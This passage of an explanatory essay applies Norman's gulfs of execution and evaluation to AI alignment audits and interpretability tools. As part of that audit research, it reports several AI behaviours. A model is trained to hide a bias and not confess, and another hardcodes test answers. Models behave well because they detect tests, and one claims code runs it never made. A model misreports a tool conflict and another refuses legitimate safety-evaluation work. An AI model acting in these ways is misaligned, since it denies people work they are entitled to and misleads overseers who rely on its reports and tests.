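# Norman's gulfs of execution and evaluation, and why AI auditors leave the output of interpretability tools unused

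## AI auditors and the tools they are given

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of an AI model's tendencies. It aims to find out whether the model flatters its users, conceals a goal or behaves well only when it suspects a test. The auditor, who may be a person, a team or another AI system, always has some way of talking to the model. Many auditors now also have interpretability tools, which report on what happens inside a model or on which parts of an input drove its output. These auditors often make little use of what the tools display. One possible explanation comes from the study of human-computer interaction, where Donald Norman and colleagues traced trouble with computers to two "gulfs", one between what a user wants and what the controls accept, and the other between what the system displays and what the user needs to know.

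In one small audit, the target is a fictitious assistant named PRISM-4. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained an open language model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to play this role. They gave it a hidden tendency to express scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation, then trained it not to confess. The auditor, an agent that runs on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5, is told none of this. It has a chat window for sending messages and setting the model's standing instructions. It also has a tool that takes no settings and returns a list of features, which are recurring patterns in PRISM-4's internal activity, each with a short label. Once the agent has written 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it must submit ten guesses, and another language model checks whether any of them describes the hidden tendency.

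Ordinary small talk will probably never reveal this tendency, and nothing in the agent's instructions suggests asking about regulation. But the feature list contains features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems. In the successful runs, the agent used these as leads and questioned PRISM-4 about AI policy until the bias showed. It succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the list and in 1 of 16 with chat alone.

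### Who audits, and what they owe at the end

Developers do much of this work on their own models. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one large language model. The card is their main deliverable, a public technical report of some two hundred pages. Its long chapter on alignment covers automated behavioural tests, a review of the training data and analyses of the model's internals. The findings also support a wider safety argument. As one step in that argument, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". The team's verdict is therefore a judgement of likelihood, and it can change. The September card rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's earlier rating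 of very low. Anthropic also has to satisfy regulators, including those who enforce California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act.

Outside evaluators usually answer a narrower question, and someone else makes the overall judgment. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, examined how well Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research, and Anthropic used the result to check its own assessment. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published sections on testing by Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Some outsiders audit the documentation instead of the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with earlier ones, and with cards from OpenAI and Google, to judge how transparent and verifiable they are.

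The British institute also publishes under its own name. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They also checked whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that can may behave well only in the test. A government institute owes its readers an assessment of whether a model reliably follows the goals its developers intended.

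Auditing agents are language models given tools and instructions to carry out an audit by themselves. Anthropic introduced three in 2025. The first, an investigator, examines a model at length and reports what hidden goal it found. The second designs, codes and runs tests for one named behaviour. The third holds hundreds of conversations in parallel and produces a set of worrying transcripts for a human to review. In one run, the investigator used interpretability output to hypothesise that the target model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting with the model.

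By late 2026, Anthropic was routinely using such agents itself. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the procedure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A transcript can score 6 or more only if the readings of the model's internals connect a state, such as the suspicion that it is being tested, to a concrete choice the model makes, so detecting the suspicion alone earns a lower score.

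### Black-box and white-box tools

Black-box tools only send inputs to the target model and read its outputs. The simplest is chat. The agent in AuditBench could also be given a prefilling tool, which forces the target's answer to begin with words the auditor chooses, or a tool that makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. A third tool makes the target continue raw text with no conversation around it. These three tools can help because a model may have learned to hide its secret only when it speaks as the assistant. Each tool also came with scaffolding, which is added software that automates part of the work. An auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them all and returns the answers.

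White-box tools read or change the model's internals. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. A reader can't interpret these numbers directly, so most white-box tools turn them into a usable form.

Attribution maps fall on both sides of this division. Each map scores the parts of one input by their contribution to one output. Some methods compute the scores from the model's gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if an input value changed slightly, and this requires access to the internals. Others delete or mask one part of the input at a time and measure the change in the output, which anyone who can query the model can do. With either method, the auditor sees much the same picture, usually a heat map with strong colour on the words or image regions that mattered most.

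The logit lens shows roughly which words a model would produce if it had to stop partway through its computation. At the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the activation vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what the model writes next. The lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues applied it at layer 50 and kept only the positions where this early prediction differed sharply from the final one. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* demonstrates a newer, related method that uses a lens fitted to each model. When the model Qwen answered a question about how many legs a spider has, without writing out any reasoning, the top entry in the lens was "spiders".

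Steering changes the model instead of reading it. The auditor, or whoever built the tool, first computes a direction by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on a contrasting prompt, for instance an honest answer minus a deceptive one. The tool then adds a multiple of that direction to the model's activations while it writes:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Here $x$ is the original activation vector, $v$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. In AuditBench, the agent types an ordinary message, gets one normal reply and one steered reply, and has to work out for itself what the difference means.

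The most readable tools describe internal activity in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In principle the auditor can ask it anything, though the agent in AuditBench could not: its tool put one standard question to the oracle, five times at each token, over fifty fixed prompts. A natural language autoencoder needs no question. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe it, the method uses two models that both start as copies of the target. The first receives a single activation vector and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the average squared error

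$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original vector, $z$ the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ the second model's reconstruction. A description that leaves out too much gives a poor reconstruction, so the first model learns to put in what matters.

The auditor picks a token and reads a description a few short paragraphs long. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions referred to a user whose first language was "really" Russian, well before any Russian appeared in the reply. That led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The descriptions also contain false claims about the text in the model's context, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes and not trusting single details.

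### Features and the equation behind them

The feature list in the PRISM-4 audit came from a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. This is a trained network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{K} f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $x$ is the model's activity at one token in one layer. Each $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a list of numbers as long as $x$ that the SAE learns during training and that stays fixed afterward. The strength $f_i$ is the amount of that feature present at this token, and it is zero or positive. If feature 12 stands for legislation and has strength 3 at some token, the sum includes three times $d_{12}$. The bias $b$ is a constant added whatever the text.

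$K$, the number of features, is much larger than the number of entries in $x$. The lecture notes *Sparse Autoencoders* give the reason: a layer of the kind they discuss has about 12,000 dimensions, and the internet contains far more than 12,000 concepts. What keeps the result legible is that nearly all the strengths are zero at any one token. Google PAIR, a research group at Google, explains how training achieves this, by penalising the SAE both for poor reconstruction and for using many features at once. The strengths themselves come from a simple formula, which Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* writes as

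$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$$

where $W_{enc}$ and $b_{enc}$ are learned numbers and $\sigma$ is a function that, in Goodfire's version, turns every negative value into zero.

A feature dashboard is a page that displays one feature, and it reflects three parts of the main equation. The index $i$ identifies the page. The strength $f_i$ appears as highlighting on example texts, darker where the feature is stronger. The direction $d_i$ determines the lists of words that the feature makes more or less likely. No page shows the bias or the error that the "≈" stands for, so an auditor who works from dashboards can't see what the dictionary fails to capture.

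Attribution graphs are also built from features. The software takes one prompt and one completion, estimates from gradients how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output, and draws the result as a network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one to study a case where Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature outcompeted an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The "ends in 91" feature came from an answer the model had worked out while reading the question.

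### One dashboard, panel by panel

The best-known public collection of dashboards is Neuronpedia, which its *Introduction* describes as an open source platform for interpretability research. Users can search more than 50 million features and other directions inside models, either by the meaning of the labels or by entering a text to see which features respond to it most.

Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* is a guide to a single page, which it concedes "can seem a little overwhelming at first". At the top left is the explanation, a short label that a language model wrote after reading the texts on which the feature is strongest. Users can vote on it or add their own. Some labels have a score of up to 100, also produced by a language model. One current Neuronpedia recipe gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each peak and the ten words the feature promotes most. The recipe does not always work.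 For one feature of Google's Gemma 3 27B, the site shows the labelling model's rough working, including a reminder to be concise, in place of an explanation.

The statistics and the two word lists, positive logits and negative logits, appear below the label. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token. The positive list contains the tokens whose scores the feature raises, and the negative list contains those whose scores it lowers. The activation density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. Another panel lists correlated neurons, the individual units of the model that tend to be active when the feature is.

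The top activations are the passages from a large body of text in which the feature activated most strongly, and for most readers they are the main evidence for the label. A test box immediately shows where the feature responds in any sentence the user types. The remaining controls are for keeping records, through comments, bookmarks and lists of features to share. A program can fetch the same data without using the page.

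Neuronpedia pages vary greatly in how clearly they show what a feature represents. One page shows a feature that is active on 0.003% of tokens and whose most promoted tokens are nearly all forms of the word "dashboard", so hardly anyone would need the label. Another page comes from the SAE that Sheshadri and colleagues used for PRISM-4. Its feature is labeled "guidance on how to" and is active on 0.598% of tokens. The promoted tokens include "Contest", "Gut" and assorted punctuation, all with the same weak score of 0.07. An auditor could study that page for some time without learning whether the feature has anything to do with a hidden bias.

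Auditors often don't use relevant tool output, and even an informative feature label may not change what they investigate. When another AuditBench model cannot solve a programming problem, it cheats by writing code that only returns the expected test answers. The SAE list for that model included a closely related feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents were shown this feature but kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

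## Norman's account of the two gulfs

The agents in that last audit had a useful clue and didn't use it. In the mid-1980s, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego described a similar problem with ordinary machines, some of which gave people all the information they needed but in a form that took too much work to use. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, asked why some of the new graphical programs, in which users move objects around a screen instead of typing commands, felt so natural but could also be tedious. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, extended the question to any device that people find hard to operate, including bath taps and his own refrigerator.

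Norman credits the image of the gulfs to Hollan and Hutchins, who suggested it while the three were revising the earlier paper, although the gulfs are usually named after him.

### Bath taps and refrigerators

Norman starts from a mismatch between psychological and physical variables. Psychological variables are the quantities a person cares about because they bear on that person's goals. Physical variables are the machine's own quantities, which the controls act on.

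Someone running a bath cares about how warm the water is and how fast the tub fills. With two separate taps, though, the bather controls the flow of hot water and the flow of cold. Norman gives the relation between the two pairs in words. Written out, it is

$$F = h + c, \qquad T = \frac{h\,T_h + c\,T_c}{h + c}$$

where $h$ and $c$ are the hot and cold flows, $T_h$ and $T_c$ are their temperatures, $F$ is the total flow and $T$ is the temperature of the mixture. Suppose the hot water is at 60°C, the cold is at 10°C and each tap delivers five litres a minute. The bath then fills at ten litres a minute and 35°C. To reach 40°C at the same total flow, the bather has to raise the hot tap to six litres and lower the cold to four, both at once. Nobody does this arithmetic in the bathroom. People fiddle with both taps and feel the water.

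The bather may also not know which tap is hot or which way it turns, and if each tap has its own spout, the mixture is hard to judge. Changes in plumbing have gradually solved most of these problems. A shared spout mixes the water before the bather has to judge it. A single lever also lets the bather directly control what they care about, since moving it in one direction changes the flow and moving it in another changes the temperature. A first-time user still has to find out which movement does what, and can see less of the mechanism than with two taps.

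The refrigerator was worse. It had two compartments and two controls, with the labels "freezer" and "fresh food", so anyone would assume that each control set the temperature of one compartment. In fact each affected both. In Norman's notation,

$$V_1 = f(M_1, M_2), \qquad V_2 = g(M_1, M_2)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the settings of the controls and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variables they affect, here the two temperatures. An instruction plate listed combinations of letters and numbers for various purposes and told the owner to allow 24 hours for the temperatures to settle. Norman suspected that the machine had only one thermostat and one cooling unit, and that one control set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. An owner who knew this could have managed. Without it, and with a day's wait after every adjustment, trial and error was almost hopeless.

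The audit of PRISM-4 has the same structure. The agent was looking for a hidden tendency in the model's behaviour, but the sparse autoencoder output feature strengths, so someone or something had to translate between the two.

### Two gulfs and seven stages

Norman describes two gulfs between a person's goals and a physical system. The gulf of execution runs from the goals to the system, where the user has to translate what they want into actions that the controls accept. The gulf of evaluation runs from the system back to the goals, because the user has to work out from what the machine displays whether things are going well.

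Norman divides the user's activity into seven stages and illustrates them with someone writing a letter on a word processor of the time. The writer put layout codes into the text and saw their effect only in a formatted printout. The first stage is establishing the goal, the state the person wants to reach, which in this example is a letter that conveys its message to the recipient. The gulf of execution starts from the goal and the gulf of evaluation leads back to it, so the goal belongs to neither gulf.

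A person crosses the gulf of execution in three stages. Forming the intention means deciding to act in a way that serves the goal. The writer sees that a printed draft doesn't look right and intends to improve its appearance. That intention is too vague to act on, so the writer narrows it to changing the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs, and then to replacing the code ".pp" with ".sp" throughout the file. Specifying the action sequence means working out which editing commands will make the replacement. Executing the action, the only physical stage of the three, means typing those commands.

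The other three stages cross the gulf of evaluation. The writer perceives the system state by looking at the new printout, interprets it by recognising that the paragraphs are now in block form, and evaluates it by comparing it with the original goal and intentions. Even if every command worked and the paragraphs are in block form, the letter may still look bad. Before any of these stages, the writer must format and print the file, which takes another intention and another set of commands. A user may therefore have to cross the gulf of execution a second time to learn whether the first attempt succeeded.

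### Semantic and articulatory distance

Hutchins and colleagues explain what makes a gulf wide by treating every interface as a language. A typed command, the turn of a steering wheel and the position of a needle on a dial are all expressions in such a language. Each expression has a meaning and a physical form, and the user can have trouble with either.

Semantic distance is the distance between what the user wants to say or learn and the meaning of the expressions available. For execution, Hutchins and colleagues ask whether the user can say what they want at all, and whether they can say it concisely. With a Turing machine, the very simple abstract computer of mathematical theory, the user can express any computation, but only as a long sequence of tiny steps that look nothing like the user's purpose. The computer scientist Alan Perlis called this the Turing tar-pit, where anything can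 be done but nothing worth doing is easy.

On the side of evaluation, their example is a water tank. The user wants to control how fast the water rises, but the only meter shows the current level. To find the rate, the user has to read the meter, wait, read it again and work out

$$\text{rate} = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{t_2 - t_1}$$

where $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the levels at times $t_1$ and $t_2$. If the meter reads 40 centimetres and then 46 centimetres two minutes later, the water is rising at 3 centimetres a minute. After any adjustment to the valve, the user has to start again. The meter is accurate and easy to read, and everything the user needs is in its readings. What makes it a poor display is that the user thinks in rates and the meter gives levels. A second display, which shows the rate of change directly, removes the calculation.

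Articulatory distance is the distance between the meaning of an expression and its physical form. Most words have arbitrary forms that people have to learn, but "boom" sounds something like an explosion. Interfaces can use the same kind of resemblance, as when moving a mouse to the left moves the cursor to the left. On the output side, Hutchins and colleagues compare a moving graph with a table of numbers. Both can contain the same information about a changing quantity, and so be equal in semantic distance. But the graph rises when the quantity rises, while the reader of the table has to compare figures.

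The water tank example shows why it helps to distinguish the two distances. If a screen prints the rate of change as a new figure every few seconds, the user no longer has to calculate it, so the semantic distance is short. But the user still has to read a column of digits to notice that the water is rising faster and faster, which a moving line would make obvious at a glance. Improving only the meter's typeface would not solve the main problem, which is that the user has to calculate the rate.

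The following table shows how Hutchins and colleagues match the distances to the stages. The short names in the second column come from Norman's later version of the scheme in *The Design of Everyday Things*.

| Stage in 1986 | Later name | Gulf | Distance the user crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing the goal | Goal | Neither | None |
| Forming the intention | Plan | Execution | Semantic |
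| Specifying the action sequence | Specify | Execution | Articulatory |
| Executing the action | Perform | Execution | None |
| Perceiving the system state | Perceive | Evaluation | None |
| Interpreting the state | Interpret | Evaluation | Articulatory |
| Evaluating the state against the goal | Compare | Evaluation | Semantic |

In executing and perceiving, the user is in physical contact with the system, pressing the keys or seeing the screen, so neither stage has a distance to cross. Both can still go wrong, and Norman complained that theorists paid too little attention to input devices.

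The width of each gulf depends on the task as well as the interface. Hollan, Hutchins and colleagues (1986), in *Graphical Interfaces for Simulation*, call it an "egregious error" to discuss an interface's design apart from the task it is meant to support. They were describing Steamer, a training program for the engineers of steam-powered ships and the source of the water-tank displays. Its users could watch animated flows in the pipes and click on a pump to turn it on or off. This was useful because the diagrams resembled the ones experts seemed to use when reasoning about the plant. The graphics alone would not have guaranteed that the program was useful.

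Hutchins and colleagues make the same point with two musical instruments. The piano is more direct than the violin for playing middle C, because it has one key for the note, while a violinist has to find the right place on a string. The violin is more direct for vibrato, the small variation in pitch that makes a note expressive, because a pianist never touches the strings. The width of a feature dashboard's gulfs therefore depends on what the auditor wants from it. On the same page, the gulfs might be narrow for an auditor asking what a text is about and wide for one asking whether the model is hiding something.

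### Two ways to bridge a gulf, and what each costs

A designer can move the system towards the user, and every user then benefits from work done once. To narrow the gulf of execution, the designer provides commands in the terms of the task, so that an accountant can work with budgets and leave the low-level operations to the machine. To narrow the gulf of evaluation, the designer displays the quantity the user wants, as in the second water-tank display.

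However, a command that closely fits one task is of little use for others. Norman gives the example of an apple-peeler, which is excellent for peeling apples but not for other jobs. In the extreme case Hutchins and colleagues describe, a system makes everything in its specialised domain easy and everything else impossible. Displays have the same problem. For example, the rate-of-change display would not help someone who needed to know whether the tank was about to overflow.

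Some designers have tried to keep both advantages. The programming language Lisp and the operating system Unix started with small sets of general operations and let users build specialised ones from them. As these accumulated, the systems grew so large that even experts did not know everything in them, according to Hutchins and colleagues. Users no longer had to compose each operation from simple parts, but they had to find the right one among a great many.

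The two early texts are clear that a tool's level should match the level of the user's intention, but they are rather vague about how to tell when it does. Hollan returned to the problem four decades later in *Making Abstraction Concrete* (Min, Hollan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 457 papers on interactive systems and proposed a third gulf, the gulf of abstraction, between the way the user represents information and the way the system does. An overshoot occurs when the system's level is too high for the user, as when a summary is so short that the reader has to go back to the source documents. An undershoot occurs when the level is too low, as when a language model generates pages of text and leaves the reader to find the main points.

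Min and colleagues argue that the original model treats abstraction only indirectly and leaves out the transformations that happen inside the system. Their new gulf overlaps heavily with semantic distance, and they equate the two in one example. Their more useful addition is a direction, which indicates whether a designer should show more detail or less. A designer who knows only that the semantic distance is large can't tell which is needed, and choosing wrongly would make the distance larger.

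Alternatively, the user can move towards the system by learning, through training or long use, to think about the task in the system's terms. The system stays as general as it was, but each user has to spend time and effort learning. Practice alone makes the gulf easier to cross but does not narrow it.

Learning the system's terms can also limit what a user thinks of doing. Hutchins and colleagues point out that a specialised interface may make some intentions hard to carry out, but a user who has adopted the interface's way of thinking may never form those intentions, and so would have nothing to complain about. This could be serious for an auditor, since someone who has learned to think of a model as a collection of labelled features may stop asking about anything for which the dictionary has no feature.

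A single design can also involve tradeoffs, because helping with one stage can hinder another. In Norman's account, menus help people form intentions and specify actions by showing the options, but they often slow execution. Extra information on a screen can help with evaluation but distract the user from choosing what to do next. It also takes up space, and on 1986 computers it took noticeable time to draw.

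### Design model, user's model and system image

To cross either gulf in an unfamiliar situation, a user needs some idea of how the machine works. Norman calls this idea the user's model and distinguishes it from the design model, which is the designer's conception of the system. The user can form their model only from the system image, which consists of the controls and displays, the manual, the help pages and the error messages.

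Users see only the system image, not the design model, so a designer may understand a system perfectly and still leave them with a wrong picture of it. The refrigerator's engineers presumably knew how the cooling worked, but the labels suggested two independent controls and the instruction plate explained nothing. Documentation is part of the system image, but Norman warns that people do not always read it, so the product alone may have to show them how it works.

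Norman thought getting these models right mattered more than anything else in a design, and cited VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, as evidence. Its command names were cryptic and easy to confuse, and it ran on small machines that could show only 24 rows of 40 characters. It succeeded anyway, in Norman's view largely because its grid of figures matched the way accountants and budget planners already thought about their work. One of its two designers was a business student who needed such a tool. Norman added that a good model is much easier to provide for a program with one task and one kind of user than for a general-purpose system, where it may be impossible.

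For example, a sparse autoencoder's design model includes an error term, the part of the activation that the features don't reconstruct, but the dashboards that make up most of the system image omit it. An auditor who learns about the tool from these dashboards could easily come to believe that the features account for the whole activation.

Min and colleagues observe that people usually build a stable mental model of a system by using it, and that this is harder with a language model because its responses are unpredictable and may come at almost any level of abstraction. An auditor who questions an activation oracle, or another tool that replies in words, could have this problem even if each answer is readable.

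### Limits the authors set themselves

Norman calls the account an approximate theory and considers this a strength. Engineers routinely use simplified models of bridges and circuits, and a rough model of human action can be good enough for design if the designer knows where it fails. Norman did not believe that the stages were really separate. They divide a continuous process, which could be divided in other ways. In two earlier talks he used four stages, and he later arrived at seven by separating goals from intentions and dividing evaluation more finely.

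People also skip stages, repeat them or take them out of order, and someone monitoring a complex process may form a goal only after observing something. Norman's later book states that most behaviour does not go through all the stages in order. An auditor who goes straight from a display to a new query, with no sign of interpretation in between, therefore does not contradict Norman's account.

The lack of measurement is a bigger obstacle to testing the theory. Hutchins and colleagues suppose that the gulfs cause mental effort, and that an interface feels less direct the more effort it takes to use. But they give no unit for the size of either gulf, and say they know of no way to measure the trade-offs between the factors. The account can therefore suggest where a user is likely to have trouble, and it can be used to compare two displays of the same tank for the same user, but it can't predict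 how often people will give up on a display or how much of their failure to use it comes from the gulfs.

Other researchers have proposed additional gulfs. *A Multiliteracy Model for Interactive Visualization Literacy* (2026) draws on Lam's proposal for a gulf of goal formation, which reflects how much effort it can take people exploring data to decide what to do next. *Interactive AI Alignment* (2023) adds a process gulf, which spans both of the original ones because users may want to control how an AI system produces its output and to check afterwards how it did so. In 1985 the usual example was a text editor, and few people needed to check how it carried out a command.

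The most important limit for auditors is the user's knowledge of the task. Hutchins and colleagues warn against equating directness with ease of use. Even if an interface is so good that users stop noticing it, the task's own difficulties remain, and users now face them directly. A user who knows too little about the task to form an intention may complain that the system is hard to use, but a more direct interface will not supply the missing knowledge.

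An auditor can easily be in this position. A clear label makes it easy to see that a feature stands for legislation, but judging whether a model with a concealed bias about regulation would show unusual activity in that feature requires knowledge of language models that the label does not provide. Two auditors might therefore ignore the same feature list for different reasons. A clearer display would help an auditor who finds the labels obscure, but it would do little for one who understands every label and doesn't know what a hidden bias would look like.

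## What it means for an explanation to go unused

Some auditors don't use a feature list because nobody gave them one. Others have the list and understand it, but reach the same verdict they would have reached without it. The output goes unused in both cases, but for very different reasons, and Norman's gulfs can explain only some of them.

### Five kinds of non-use

The audit of PRISM-4, the model with a concealed bias against AI regulation, can illustrate five ways in which an output goes unused.

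| Case | In the audit of PRISM-4 | Could a gulf be the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The auditor has only the chat window. | No. The auditor has no controls or display to struggle with. |
| Never opened | The auditor has the feature list but only chats. | Yes, if the auditor can't see how the tool would help. No, if the auditor has no time or no reason to look. |
| Opened but not understood | The auditor can't tell what the label "guidance on how to" refers to. | Yes, the gulf of evaluation. |
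| Understood but not acted on | The auditor reads a label about AI governance and keeps asking about other things. | Yes, if the auditor can't turn the label into a question for the model. No, if the auditor has good reason to distrust it. |
| Acted on, with no effect on the verdict | The auditor asks about regulation, sees the bias and submits the same guesses as before. | Rarely. The auditor has got as far as the evidence and gives it little weight. |

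We can tell whether a gulf is responsible by imagining a tool that accepts questions in the auditor's own words and answers in the same terms. If the auditor would use that tool but not the real one, the obstacle is the distance between the auditor's question and the real tool's language. If the auditor would ignore even the ideal tool, something else is the cause.

An interpretability tool's output counts as unused only if it should have changed the auditor's verdict, or their confidence in it, and didn't. An auditor can use the output and still reach the same verdict. For example, an auditor who suspects a hidden goal may search the features, find nothing and keep a favourable verdict, which is now slightly better supported.

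Misuse is a different problem from all five. An auditor who copies a false claim from a natural language autoencoder into a report has used the output but trusted it too much. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI agents that check websites against accessibility standards, cites work by Buçinca and colleagues showing that explanations may not stop people from relying too heavily on an AI system. It adds that a fluent explanation may be especially persuasive when it uses the terminology of the standard the auditor is applying.

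A designer who follows Norman shortens semantic distance by putting a tool's output in the auditor's own terms, but this may also lead auditors to rely on the output when they shouldn't. If an experiment measured only how often auditors relied on the tool, misuse could look like an improvement.

### The argument in five premises

The hypothesis being tested is that the two gulfs explain much of why auditors leave the output of interpretability tools unused. It rests on five premises, each of which could be refuted by a different finding.

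1. Auditors had the outputs and did not use them. Records showing that most auditors had no such tools, or that those who had them used them regularly, would refute this.
2. The outputs carried information that bore on the verdict. This would be false if even a reader with no trouble interpreting them, such as a classifier trained on the raw activations, could not use them to do better.
3. The auditors had a formed question. This would be false if they typically opened the tools without knowing what they were looking for, and worked out their questions along the way.
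4. The loss came in translating between that question and the tool's terms. Auditors who could explain correctly what a display meant for their question, and still ignored it, would count against this.
5. Narrowing that distance raises both use and success. An experiment would refute this if it put the tool's controls and displays into the auditor's terms and found no more correct verdicts than before.

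Premises 1 to 3 rule out the competing explanations that tools were missing, outputs were uninformative or auditors had no clear question. Premise 4 is the central claim of Norman's account, and premise 5 is its practical prediction. The argument may hold for one audit and fail for another, so the evidence is more likely to show how much of the non-use the gulfs explain than to give a yes-or-no answer.

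No study has yet tested the gulf model directly on people or agents who audit AI models for safety. The closest study is *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), in which people checked the work of an AI agent that had broken a spreadsheet task into steps. The researchers sorted participants' difficulties under Norman's two gulfs and a third, the gulf of envisioning, which covers trouble forming goals and imagining possibilities. Participants liked having an explanation beside each step but often found it insufficient. One complained that the agent did not explain why it had picked one option over others, and four noted that the computed values did not show the logic behind them. These complaints fit the gulf of evaluation well. But the researchers used the gulfs to organise what people had told them and did not test whether a wider gulf leads to less use.

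*ShellVis* (2026) comes closer to premise 5, though its users were programmers. The tool displays what a shell script (a file of operating-system commands) is doing, and its designers meant it to narrow the gulf of evaluation. Participants rated its helpfulness at 4.9 out of 5. Asked about the gulf of execution, one participant thought the visible error messages helped a little with choosing commands, but added that "it's always better to know the commands beforehand". The ratings show that people liked the tool, but an auditor might like a tool as much and still submit the wrong verdict.

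Research on auditing agents does measure success. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the usual method, the auditing game, in which researchers implant a hidden behaviour in a model and compare how well an agent uncovers it with and without a tool. AuditBench, the source of PRISM-4, works this way. The results can vary a great deal with how the researchers trained the target model, and it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that nobody implanted. A gain in an auditing game is therefore weaker evidence of a tool's value in a real audit than of its value in the game.

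### Interpretability results in developers' assessments

Anthropic's system cards are the most detailed record here of real audits, and they mostly count against premise 1. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes one early use of interpretability tools. The model behaved well in tests but tended to remark that it was being tested. Researchers gave it 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity to misbehave, for instance by deleting evidence against itself. It said it suspected a test in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none.

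The researchers then steered the model away from internal directions associated with fiction, fakery and testing, which amounts to a negative $\alpha$ in the steering equation. All of these interventions made the model voice suspicion less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8% to 9% of the scenarios. Steering away from ten random features produced no misbehaviour, so the disturbance from steering probably did not cause the misbehaviour by itself. On a set of scenarios about financial crime, however, the model never misbehaved under any intervention.

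Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised when it was being tested. It still judged the model very likely to be among the most trustworthy systems yet released, partly because an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without any steering. The interpretability work changed Anthropic's confidence in its tests but not its verdict on the model. The company called for more realistic tests and recommended that white-box audits become a standard part of safety evaluation before release.

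In the February 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the tools mostly changed how researchers explained behaviour they had already noticed. In the rigged code tool case, the researchers saw active features related to bugs and deception and asked whether the model was lying when it reported 491. The attribution graph suggested a more innocent cause, but features for deception also became active after the model answered, and an activation oracle described the reply as deceptive. Anthropic's eventual account was that the model substituted the number without intending to deceive, but then recognised that its report was misleading.

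In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that earlier Claude models refused some requests to help with safety research, and Anthropic reproduced the problem. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to make evaluation prompts more realistic, saying this would "defeat safety evaluations", although the purpose was to improve them. The researchers wondered whether this reason was a cover story. Features for harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was reading the prompt, and the researchers found no sign of concealment in its reply beyond what the prompt had already set off. They concluded that the model had really interpreted the request as harmful.

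Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6's ability to recognise tests was not hiding any important alignment problem, and cited its interpretability work as one reason, along with better tests and the model's behaviour in pilot use.

By September 2026 the process was largely automatic. For Claude Mythos 5.1, an investigator built on Claude read transcripts and natural-language descriptions of the model's activations, looking for places where the internal state differed from what the model had written. Claude then sorted the findings into patterns, and people reviewed those patterns. In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that in its "runs" the second version won decisively. It could not run code in that session, and the descriptions of its activations included the phrase "never actually ran it". In other transcripts, the model described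 an action as routine while internally representing it as against the rules.

Anthropic listed ten such patterns and found that none indicated a significant misalignment concern, partly because earlier models had shown similar ones. This is the clearest example of auditors reading outputs and following them up without changing the verdict. The company did raise its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk that season, but it attributed the change to disclosures of observed behaviour, specifically incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

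That need not mean Anthropic undervalued the internal evidence. The investigator mostly read transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged, so it was more likely to explain a known problem than to discover a new one. Most of the transcripts also came from an early version of the model. There is still reason to be cautious about the verdicts. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the card for another model in the series, points out that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the target, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that some of that card's conclusions are more confident than the methods justify.

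In these cases, researchers used the tools' output regularly, and it affected their explanations and confidence more often than their final verdict. But published cards reveal little about non-use. A team that spends an afternoon on a dashboard and learns nothing has little reason to write about it, so readers never find out how many outputs the researchers passed over. The cases also come from a single company, whose researchers built many of the tools themselves and so had smaller gulfs to cross than a newcomer would.

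### What outside evaluators can open

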